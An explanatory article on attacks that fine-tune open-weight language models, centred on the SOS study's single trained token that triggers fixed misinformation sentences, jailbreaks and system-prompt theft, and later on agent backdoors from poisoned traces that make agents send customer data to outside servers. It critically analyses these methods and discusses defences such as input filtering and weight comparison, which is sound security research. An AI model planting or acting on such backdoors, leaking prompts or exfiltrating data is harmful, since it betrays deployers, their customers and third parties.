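# Backdoor, jailbreak and prompt-stealing attacks through fine-tuning of open-weight language models

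## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and the three attacks

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. Open release lets a small firm run a model on its own machines and adapt it to its own work. It also lets anyone publish an altered copy, and people who download that copy have few ways to check what changed.

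Researchers have shown that an attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model to misbehave only when a chosen condition holds (a backdoor), to stop refusing harmful requests (a jailbreak), or to reveal its operator's confidential instructions (prompt stealing). SOS, a 2024 study, did all three with a single trained token.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) describes the standard design. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, and a lookup table turns that number into a token embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In a model with about seven billion weights, the table has roughly 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The input's embeddings pass through a stack of layers, which adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens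 before it. An output layer converts the last token's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a model should find "Berlin" the likeliest next token, "Bonn" much less likely and "Paris" less likely still. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

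p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Nothing else in the model determines what it writes. A polite refusal and a hidden misbehaviour both occur because the model assigns high probability to certain continuations after certain inputs. Training can shift those probabilities for a narrow class of inputs while barely changing them for other inputs.

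A company that builds a chatbot writes a system prompt, a text that tells the model its role and rules. The software places this text before the user's message in the same input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of deployed models to this use of one channel for both instructions and data.

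### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a desired output, and training makes small adjustments to the model's weights so that the desired output becomes more probable. The main methods differ in which weights they change.

Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a matrix W, the LoRA version uses W + BA, in which B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is eight columns wide and A is eight rows high, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a method that fine-tunes a 65-billion-weight model on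 a single graphics processor. The same review cites an experiment on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. LoRA trained only 37.7 million numbers and matched full fine-tuning on the tasks tested. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), however, reports earlier work on a smaller model, T5-base, where LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks.

The fine-tuning method also affects which weights change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did. It left the embedding table and output layer bit-for-bit identical to the original, so comparing only the embedding tables would not have revealed the training.

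Soft prompt tuning alters no existing weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only a few extra embeddings, called a soft prompt, that go in front of the input. Each has the same length as a real word's embedding but need not correspond to any word, so training can give it any values. They found that the method matched full fine-tuning in models with more than a few billion weights. Soft prompts can also be used for defence. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, use one to help a model keep its system prompt secret.

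### From developer to deployer

In a hypothetical case, a developer gathers text from the web, takes example dialogues from outside suppliers, trains a model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such files. A volunteer group downloads them and publishes a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely (in 4 or 8 bits, for example, instead of 32) so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Someone else fine-tunes the model for customer service and publishes the result. A travel company, the deployer, finds the customer-service version, writes a system prompt containing its booking rules and puts the model on its website. The company has had no dealings with the developer and may know the person who did the fine-tuning only by a username.

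Chains like this are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees from base models to their fine-tuned descendants. Along these lines of descent, model descriptions grew shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the site's download records and found that three groups which mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Users therefore often take a model from someone other than its maker, though nothing suggests that these groups do anything improper. The paper also found that models with openly available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. People who download the other models cannot check the training data for suspicious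 examples.

An attacker can act at several points in the chain. A data supplier controls some of the training examples but not the weights, and can deceive the developer by inserting examples that teach unwanted behaviour, known as poisoned data. A republisher has the weights and can train them however it likes before passing them on. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, identify poisoned datasets and tampered pre-trained models, both uploaded for others to build on, as the two commonly exploited routes. A republisher does not need to offer a complete model, because users also share LoRA matrices as separate files, called adapters, for others to merge into their own copies.

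The original publisher has the same power over the weights, with the added advantage that no clean earlier version exists for comparison. It can also exploit honest parties later in the chain. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model looked harmless at full precision but became harmful when quantized with widely used tools. In the imaginary chain, the volunteer group would have activated the harmful behaviour without knowing it was there.

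In the last position, the person who runs the model is the one who modifies it. They can download a model, train away its refusals at home and use the result without deceiving anyone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one more kind of access, through paid services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. This access matters mainly for closed models.

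### Who is harmed, and what is lost

A model with a backdoor behaves as expected until its trigger appears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built small test models that answered factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt contained a certain phrase, the models endorsed the user's mistake. Such an attack harms the deployer and the people who rely on the deployer's product. It compromises what security engineers call integrity, the assurance that a system does what its owner intended. The attacker does not have to be present when the trigger appears. Li and colleagues note that triggers have grown from single words to long templates, topics and cues in another language. If the trigger is a topic or the length of the input, an ordinary customer can set it off by accident.

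Removing refusals is different because the person who alters the model is often its willing user and gets the intended behaviour. The change removes the developer's restrictions on use, and any harm falls on third parties, such as the targets of a fraud that the model helped to write. The deployer becomes a victim only if someone has republished the model without disclosing that they removed its refusals. Refusals can also weaken without an attacker, as Li and colleagues found in their own tests of fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples. Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" only for attacks by prompt and call attacks by fine-tuning "fine-tuning circumvention". Here, "jailbreak" covers any means of getting a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse, though the cases discussed below involve fine-tuning. The categories can also overlap, since a backdoor may be designed to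 make the model comply with harmful requests.

Prompt stealing breaches the deployer's confidentiality. A system prompt can take a good deal of work to write, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that companies may regard it as a commercial secret. Yang and colleagues examined leaked prompts and found that every one revealed enough about how the application worked for a competitor to copy it, and that 1.6 per cent exposed access credentials. The developer of one popular travel-planning application had written the key to a paid mapping service into the prompt. A model trained to leak its prompt reveals the secrets the deployer puts there, usually to someone who can use the finished application like any other customer.

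### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers recur in this research. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears when it is meant to. Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary inputs, and it indicates whether the owner would notice the alteration in normal use. Suppose a tester who knows the trigger puts 100 triggered and 100 ordinary questions to an original model and to an altered copy, with these invented results:

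| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour on 100 triggered questions | 2 | 96 |
| Planted behaviour on 100 ordinary questions | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers on 100 ordinary questions | 81 | 80 |

The altered model has an attack success rate of 96 per cent and a clean accuracy of 80 per cent. The tester also needs the original model's results, because if the original had shown the behaviour on 60 of the triggered questions, most of the 96 would not be due to the attack. The one-point fall in correct answers is not evidence of a real change, because at this level of accuracy chance alone moves a 100-question score by about four points. Khilar's working backdoors showed the same pattern, with attack success close to 100 per cent and clean accuracy unchanged at about 88 per cent.

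Now take away the tester's knowledge of the trigger. If q is the share of a benchmark's questions that happen to contain it, the score comes out as

score = (1 − q) × accuracy without the trigger + q × accuracy with it

and when q is zero the second term vanishes, however bad the planted behaviour may be. If one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would have about a one-in-ten chance of including it even once, and the result would look like a single wrong answer. Guessing is little better. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and a trigger may be longer than that. Reading the weights as one would read a program is no simple remedy either, since, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source software.

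Benchmarks miss the other two attacks because a test of general knowledge contains no harmful requests to refuse and no confidential system prompt to leak. A tester would spot a jailbroken model at once by asking it a few harmful questions. For jailbreaks, the success rate measures compliance with harmful requests, while for prompt stealing it measures recovery of the hidden text, so a reader cannot compare rates from two studies without knowing what each counted.

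### Attacks by wording alone

Much of the public discussion of jailbreaks and leaked prompts concerns attacks in which a user who needs only access to the finished product finds words that get round an unaltered model's training. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of prompt theft on 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms. They sent each application adversarial queries collected from public security communities and repeated every query ten times. On every platform more than 80 per cent of the applications leaked their prompts, although about half of those that leaked had explicit instructions to keep the prompt secret. The count may include some false leaks. When the researchers could not reach a developer to confirm a leak, they accepted text that came back with consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten attempts and that two reviewers judged genuine, but a model could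 in principle invent the same false prompt repeatedly. Even with some allowance for that, the leak rate is high enough that studies of trained-in prompt stealing have to show how much the unaltered model would have leaked anyway.

A prompt-based attack works only while its text is in the model's input. The operator can filter that input, and the model is unchanged for the next user. Fine-tuning stores the behaviour in the weights, so every copy of them includes it. The behaviour may also survive later training. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted through both a downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. It is less certain how far this holds for newer models. When Li and colleagues re-ran published attacks under common conditions, direct edits to the weights that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent ones. In earlier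 work on larger models, a backdoor transferred almost perfectly from one language to another, but it did not transfer at all in models with one to four billion weights.

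## SOS: one trained token used for all three attacks

In July 2024, three researchers at CISPA, a German information security research centre, and one at Microsoft published *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024), which describes a technique that could carry out all three attacks. They trained a single token embedding and stored it in an open-weight model's file, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Whenever the token appeared in the input, the model would write a fixed sentence, answer in a particular style, comply with harmful requests or repeat its system prompt, with a separate embedding trained for each behaviour. Without the token, the model worked exactly as before.

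The attacker in SOS is someone who republishes a model. At the time, users had to ask Meta for access to Llama 2 and wait for approval, so many downloaded other people's copies instead. The official version had about 1.41 million downloads in March 2024, while one user's quantized copy had about 248,000. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on the attacker's examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. SOS is model poisoning, so its results don't show what a data supplier could do without access to the weights.

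Zhou and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, *Be Careful About Poisoned Word Embeddings*, that had already planted a backdoor through the embedding of one word. That paper used BERT, an earlier kind of language model, and only to sort texts into categories. SOS applied the approach to models that generate text.

SOS was tested on four models, all from 2023 and small by current standards. Two are Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, which the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama on conversations shared by users. The others are Llama-2-7B-Chat ("Llama 2" below) and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The study seems to have remained a preprint. The first author's *publications* page lists it only as a 2024 preprint, and CISPA's *Ziqing Yang* page, which covers journal and conference papers up to 2026, omits it. No other group appears to have repeated the jailbreak or prompt-stealing experiments, although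 two later papers used the same mechanism on newer models for other purposes.

### Training the embedding

The technique builds on soft prompt tuning, described earlier. The attacker chooses some inputs and decides what output each should produce. The software turns an input x into its embeddings and adds one more vector, e, which starts with random values. Training then adjusts only e, to make the model more likely to write the target text y. For a target of m tokens, training reduces this quantity:

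L(e) = −[log p(y₁ | x, e) + log p(y₂ | x, e, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, e, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

This is the usual loss in language-model training, the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target passage. If the target has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. At 0.99 per token, the passage has a probability of 0.90 and the loss falls to 0.10.

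After training, the attacker copies e into the embedding table as the row for a token, either new or already in the vocabulary. The software then fetches e whenever that token appears, so anyone who knows the token can trigger the behaviour by typing it, without special access to the model.

The attacks differ only in their target text. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the target is the same sentence for every question. For the style backdoor, it is a normal answer rewritten in the chosen style. For the jailbreak, it is the opening of a reply that agrees to a harmful request. For prompt stealing, the target is the system prompt, and the new embedding takes the place of the user's message. Training therefore favours an embedding that makes the model copy whatever system prompt comes before it.

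A handful of training examples was enough in most of the tests, and none of the examples had to show normal behaviour. Conventional backdoor training changes weights that the model uses for every input, so attackers usually mix in clean examples to protect the model's ordinary performance.

One trained embedding can influence the whole answer because the model's calculations for each new token can draw on every earlier token. The embedding can also lie anywhere in a space of 4,096 dimensions, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies only 32,000 points in that space. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues examined trained embeddings as a way to check whether a model had lost information that its developers wanted to remove, and found that an auditor with enough freedom could use them to draw any information at all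 from the model. If so, it is not very surprising that one embedding can also produce a short sentence chosen in advance.

The vector does have to be in the model file. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, trained an embedding that keeps a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, from ever reaching its answer. The effect disappeared when they replaced the trained embedding with that of the nearest real token, and several attempts to get around this failed. A customer who can only type text into an unaltered model therefore has no simple way to reproduce the stored vector's effect.

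### One row of the embedding table

In the 7B models, the new embedding has 4,096 numbers. The whole model has about 6.7 billion parameters, so the attack changes roughly one in 1.6 million. Even the small LoRA update described earlier, for a single matrix, had 16 times as many numbers as the embedding.

The SOS attack overwrites one row of the model's embedding table or adds a new one. Yang, Backes and colleagues state several times that the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, which is true only if embeddings do not count as weights. But the embedding table is part of the model file, and its values are learned in training like the rest. In the later paper *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, say more narrowly that their version of the method leaves the "main transformer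 layers" unchanged, meaning the layers that process embeddings after lookup. The altered file would not match the official one, though a user might take "weights unchanged" to mean that it would.

To check for side effects, SOS ran the original and altered models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with the same random seed. The scores were identical. The published table covers the two Vicuna models and Llama 2 but omits Mistral, where the same result should hold. The software reads a row of the embedding table only when the corresponding token is in the text, so on a question without the trained token, the altered model performs exactly the same calculation as the original and gives the same answer. In the benchmark formula given earlier, q is zero. The identical scores therefore follow from the design, and any other benchmark without the token would also show no difference.

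A likely exception is language models that use a single table both to look up input tokens and to score possible output tokens. Changing a token's row in that table would slightly alter the probability of writing that token after any input, so the scores might not stay exactly the same.

The shared random seed also matters. Zhang and colleagues also changed only the trigger's row, but on samples of 43 or 50 questions their altered models scored between ten points below and about two points above the originals. Since no question contained the trigger, these differences presumably came from random sampling of output tokens.

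### Fixed sentences and pirate answers

The main results for the four models were as follows. The style column gives the number of successes in each of two sets of 100 questions.

| Model | Fixed sentence, ROUGE-L | Style, of 100 | Jailbreak with SOS, of 100 | Jailbreak with GCG, of 100 | Short system prompts copied exactly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.998–1.000 | 98 and 97 | 96 | 51 | 100 |
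| Vicuna-13B | 0.961–1.000 | 99 and 95 | 95 | 48 | 96 |
| Llama 2 | 0.971–1.000 | 98 and 99 | 60 | 21 | 98 |
| Mistral | 0.978–1.000 | 84 and 93 | 82 | 30 | 98 |

For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the researchers used three sentences: a false claim about the 2020 US election, a false claim about vaccines and a threat of violence. They tested each sentence on 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and 1,000 from RQA, a dataset of questions with answers by ChatGPT. They compared the models' answers with the target sentence using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text reappears in another in the same order and gives identical texts a score of 1. Across the 24 combinations of model, dataset and sentence, the scores ranged from 0.961 to 1.000. In the weakest case, 907 of the 1,000 answers matched the target exactly.

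This is the best-supported result in the study. The tests were large, and an unaltered model would be unlikely to answer unrelated questions with one of these sentences. However, the target was only one sentence long. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model reproduce a planted text of up to 10,000 characters.

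The style backdoor is harder to assess because each answer should be different. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite ordinary answers in the style of a film pirate and trained the embedding on a few of the rewritten answers. An older OpenAI model then rated how much each output sounded like a pirate from 0 to 10, and a rating of 7 or more counted as a success. They chose that cut-off by checking which values best separated ordinary answers from rewritten ones. Success rates ranged from 84 to 99 out of 100, and the two lowest came from Mistral. The stated aim was to preserve the answers' meaning, but the rating model judged only style, so the scores do not show whether the answers remained correct or even addressed the question.

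They also tried to make the misinformation less conspicuous by having the model work the false election claim into an otherwise natural answer about the election. They read the outputs themselves and published a successful example from Vicuna-7B, but they gave no success rate and acknowledged that some outputs worked less well than others.

### Jailbreaks and the comparison with GCG

For the jailbreak, the researchers used a public set of 500 harmful requests and held out 100 for testing. Adding the trained token made Vicuna-7B comply with 96 of the 100 test requests, Vicuna-13B with 95, Mistral with 82 and Llama 2 with 60. The researchers attributed the lower figures for Mistral and Llama 2, the two newer models, to better safety training. Unaltered Llama 2 complied with none of the test requests, so all 60 were due to the attack.

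With 100 requests, a result of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 69 per cent. The main table also gives only one figure for each model, so it does not show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the embedding from a different random start. The gap between Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 is too large for sampling error to explain, but sampling error could easily explain the one-point gap between the two Vicuna models.

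The baseline was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It automatically searches for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. GCG targets the same kind of opening as SOS, but it can use only existing tokens and leaves the model unchanged. It succeeded on 51, 48, 21 and 30 of the 100 requests for the four models, in the order of the table.

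Yang, Backes and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Training can improve an embedding in small steps because its values are continuous, whereas a search for a text prompt has to swap one token for another, and the best swap is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that a trained embedding stops working when rounded to the nearest token, which supports this explanation. The comparison was not quite even, however, because Yang, Backes and colleagues reduced GCG's batch size (the number of candidates it considers at a time) to fit it into the available memory, which may have weakened GCG.

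The two methods also suit different attackers. Someone using GCG can type the resulting string into another company's product that runs an unaltered model. Someone using SOS must either get the company to install a modified file or run the model themselves. A person who already controls the model has other options, including ordinary fine-tuning that removes refusals without any trigger. SOS's higher scores therefore reflect the advantage of access to the embedding table, and do not make it the better choice for an attacker who lacks that access.

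The researchers probably counted too many answers as successes. Their rule was that the model must not refuse and must give a "reasonable" answer, and they read a random subset of the successes to check. But they also report that Vicuna-7B refused only 4 of 100 questions, and the way they describe this result suggests that in practice they counted every answer that was not a refusal. Several of their published examples contain little that would help anyone. One, on identity theft, tells the reader to obtain personal information, steal it and use it for fraud. The researchers masked some details before publication, but the remaining text mostly restates the request as a numbered list. The training target was only an agreeable opening, so the training did not reward useful content after it.

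Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak can greatly overstate how often an attack produces harmful help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic methods for judging jailbreaks against human labels. One of its two test sets contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, and people had judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. Counting all 330 as successes would have overstated the total more than fourfold. This ratio does not carry over to SOS, because the GPT-4o mini answers came from prompt attacks, many of which disguise the request and so make an off-topic answer more likely.

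Automatic judges make mistakes too. On the same 330 answers, more than a third of those that one widely used judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. The most accurate method was JADES, which three of the four SOS authors helped to develop. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It wrongly marked about 4 per cent of the failures as successes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer to check whether its content is accurate and substantial. Reassessing SOS with either method would probably lower its jailbreak scores by an unknown amount.

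### Copying the system prompt

In the main prompt-stealing test, the researchers used instructions from the Alpaca dataset as system prompts and sent the trained token as the user's message. Vicuna-7B copied all 100 hidden instructions exactly, Llama 2 and Mistral each copied 98, and Vicuna-13B copied 96.

These instructions are usually very short. A typical one asks for two activities to do in a park. The prompt behind a commercial assistant may run to several pages and include rules, examples and an order not to disclose any of it. For a more realistic test, the team tested the Alpaca-trained embedding on a public collection of 153 prompts that people had written for ChatGPT. On Vicuna-7B, the only model with a reported result, the ROUGE-L score dropped to 0.683. A larger training set raised it to 0.816.

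An average of 0.683 could mean that the model copied about two thirds of the prompts perfectly and failed on the rest, or that it recovered most of every prompt with errors throughout. Either would worry a company whose prompt contained a password, but in the second case an attacker might not be able to tell which details were right. The researchers did not report how many of the longer prompts were recovered word for word, so the near-perfect rates apply only to short ones.

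In the table of results for the short prompts, some exact-match counts are inconsistent with the overlap scores. Vicuna-7B has 100 exact matches out of 100 but an average ROUGE-L score of 0.959, when outputs identical to their targets would average 1. Mistral has 98 exact matches but scores 0.970 on F1, another measure of overlap, although 98 perfect outputs alone would bring the average to at least 0.980. The fixed-sentence results have a similar discrepancy, with 994 exact matches out of 1,000 but a ROUGE-L score of 0.985. The researchers may have cleaned or shortened the texts differently for each measure, but they do not explain the differences. These amount to a few percentage points and do not change the overall picture, but the outputs counted as exact matches may not all be identical to their targets.

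The main results also do not include a comparison with stealing prompts by wording alone, without the trained token. The commercial applications in the study by Yang, Zeng and colleagues leaked their prompts readily, so some of the prompts that SOS recovered might have leaked without the token. The token could still be more reliable or produce a cleaner copy, but the experiment does not measure this. The later MetaBackdoor study tests prompt theft on newer models.

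### Other questions, other models

An embedding trained on one kind of question generally worked on another. On Vicuna-7B, the researchers trained fixed-sentence and style embeddings on Alpaca and tested them on RQA, then did the reverse. The fixed-sentence embedding scored 1.000 and 0.994, and the style embedding succeeded on 92 and 79 of 100 questions.

Moving an embedding to a different model was much less successful. It was possible only among the models with 4,096-number embeddings, since Vicuna-13B uses 5,120. The fixed-sentence embedding from Vicuna-7B produced one exact match in 1,000 in the original Llama and none in Llama 2. The jailbreak embedding from Vicuna-7B succeeded on 1 of 100 requests in Llama 2, and the one from Llama 2 succeeded on 4 of 100 in Vicuna-7B. Training a single embedding on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 together did not solve the problem. In Vicuna-7B, the fixed sentence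 and the jailbreak still worked well, but the style backdoor succeeded on only 19 of 100 questions, compared with 98 after training on Vicuna-7B alone. In Llama 2, the jointly trained embedding produced the fixed sentence 6 times in 1,000 and a jailbreak 11 times in 100.

The exception was the jailbreak embedding from Vicuna-7B, which scored 96 of 100 in the original Llama. Yang, Backes and colleagues suggest that this is because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama and shares its safeguards. But the original Llama was a base model that Meta had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Without a score for the unaltered Llama, it is hard to tell how much the embedding contributed, although the embedding from Llama 2 scored only 10 on the same model.

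A single trained embedding can also control models that are newer and somewhat larger than those from 2023. Zhang and colleagues, who had no part in SOS, stored one in each of four newer reasoning models with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. With the trigger present, every answer to the maths test problems ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens, compared with at most 14 per cent of answers from the unaltered models. Yang, Wu and colleagues obtained planted answers 94 per cent of the time from Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and 92 per cent of the time from a Mistral model with 24 billion. Neither paper tests jailbreaks or prompt theft.

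### Copyright tokens and fingerprints

Yang, Backes and colleagues also propose two protective uses. The first, the copyright token, is for systems that search for documents and add them to the model's input before it answers. A model's owner would train a token that makes the model disregard any passage enclosed by it, and then publish the token. Writers could put it around their work so that the model would answer from other sources. The token would not stop a developer from training on the text.

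To test the idea, the researchers wrote 20 questions, each with two short passages that supported different answers. For one question, a vehicle draws power from a battery according to the first passage and from solar panels according to the second. They used ten questions for training and ten for testing. Protecting each passage in turn gave 20 test cases.

| Model | Correct answer from the unprotected passage, of 20 | Answer from the protected passage appeared, of 20 |
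|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 15 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Mistral | 20 | 0 |

Only Mistral had a perfect score. Llama 2 used the protected passage in a quarter of the cases, and the two Vicuna models sometimes failed to give the right answer from the other passage. The test is too small to establish reliability, since a model with a true failure rate of about one in seven could still have no failures in 20 cases. The passages were also only a sentence or so long, far shorter than the articles a publisher would want to protect.

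Embeddings transfer poorly between models, so a writer using this scheme would have to rely on every developer to train a token for its own model. Anyone who wanted to use the protected text could presumably delete the tokens before passing it to the model. Companies willing to respect a writer's wishes could also use simpler methods, such as filtering marked pages out of the search results.

The second proposal is a fingerprint that would let a developer check whether a suspicious service is running its model. The developer would store a secret token in the model that produces a particular answer, then send that token to the service. Technically, this is a fixed-sentence backdoor with a different purpose. The SOS team left the idea for future work, and Yang, Wu and colleagues developed it the following year under the name PlugAE. They call the secret token a "copyright token", but it does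 not protect passages of text. Their fingerprint gave the expected answer every time in modified copies of Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral, and never in the originals.

The researchers then fine-tuned the modified models on computer code. Afterwards, the secret token still produced its answer 98 per cent of the time in the two Llama models and 78 per cent of the time in Mistral. The token's embedding had not changed, because the token did not occur in the new training text. This durability helps a developer who wants to prove ownership, but it also means that a company that downloads a model with a malicious embedding cannot assume its own fine-tuning will remove it.

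### Filtering the input and comparing files

SOS tested one defence, an input filter called ONION. It deletes words that make a sentence much less probable as ordinary language before the text reaches the model. ONION removed one trigger token in 99 per cent of cases, but others in as few as 3 per cent. The trained embedding is the same whichever token it belongs to, so the difference came entirely from the trigger's text. Other detectors examine the model's weights or behaviour rather than its input.

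Looking for an unusual embedding may not work either. Yang, Wu and colleagues plotted their trained embedding alongside those of 1,000 random Llama tokens, and it fell within the same cluster. They take this as a sign that searching for outliers would be unlikely to find it. The evidence is weak because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and a vector that looks ordinary in the plot could still be an outlier in the full space.

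When the official model is public, a simpler check is to compare the suspect model's weights with the official ones. The SOS experiments did not test this, but it follows from how the attack works. If someone republished Llama 2 with one altered embedding and no other changes, its weights would match Meta's except in one row of the embedding table. That row's position would identify the token, and therefore the trigger. If the attacker had added a new token instead, the table would have an extra row and the vocabulary an extra entry. The comparison works without knowing what the embedding does. In the LoRA runs described earlier, by contrast, the embedding table stayed identical and the changes were elsewhere in the model.

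Rounding would slightly alter most of the numbers in a quantized copy. The checker could quantize the official model the same way before comparing them, or look for a row that differed by much more than rounding could explain. Full fine-tuning would make the comparison harder because it can change many rows for legitimate reasons, but a large change to the row of a token that rarely appears in the training text would still deserve a closer look. If the original developer planted the embedding, there would be no clean file to compare against.

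## Agent backdoors from poisoned data and tampered base models

The backdoors in SOS changed what a model wrote. A model that works as an agent can also act, because software gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to a shop's order records, and carries out the actions it chooses. A backdoor can make the agent send a customer's address to a stranger while completing the task the customer requested.

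Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. A trace is a sequence of pairs:

(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

Each o is what the agent observed at that step, such as a web page, a customer's message or a tool's reply, and each a is the action it took. Fine-tuning makes each action more probable after its observation. If some traces pair a particular piece of text with a harmful action, the model learns that pairing too.

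*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways for an attacker to exploit this. The attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already contains the backdoor, or plant text on a website or in a tool so that the developer records poisoned traces. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, presented the work at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026.

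The experiments used two benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service, in which the agent looks up and changes orders or bookings, and WebArena sets tasks on websites. The planted action sent the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. Attack success rate was the share of tasks in which the agent did this. Task success, the share of tasks the agent completed, replaced clean accuracy. The main results, in per cent, include the following.

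| Route | Benchmark and model | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success | Task success | Task success before any fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 99.7 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 100 | 17.0 | 0.6 |
| Backdoored base model, then clean LoRA training | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 50, before the clean training | 100 | 17.3 | 12.0 |
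| Hostile environment | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 100 | 43.8 | 22.6 |
| Hostile environment | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 91.7 | 16.3 | 0.6 |

All these agents had a tool that could send data out, and the team added that ability to the web agent for the experiment. The rates would not apply to an agent without such access. Boisvert and colleagues argue that business software increasingly includes such tools, and that an agent limited to approved tools could still delete data or change permissions.

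### Poisoned traces

For τ-Bench, the team collected 4,000 successful retail traces from a larger Qwen model and added poisoned ones. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, 80 produced the planted action in 1 per cent of tasks, and 100 (2.5 per cent of the data) produced it in 97 per cent. On WebArena, where the training set had about 45,000 observation-action pairs, 225 poisoned pairs were the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 (1 per cent) raised the rate to 99 per cent. A supplier who contributes a small part of a developer's data could therefore plant a reliable backdoor.

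Larger models were no safer. With 5 per cent of the τ-Bench data poisoned, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 leaked data in 47 per cent of tasks, while the 7B, 14B and 32B versions all did so in 99.7 per cent. The 7B model was also more likely than the 3B model to leak data in a domain that the poisoned traces did not cover. After training on retail traces, it did so in 82 per cent of airline tasks, compared with 1 per cent for the 3B model.

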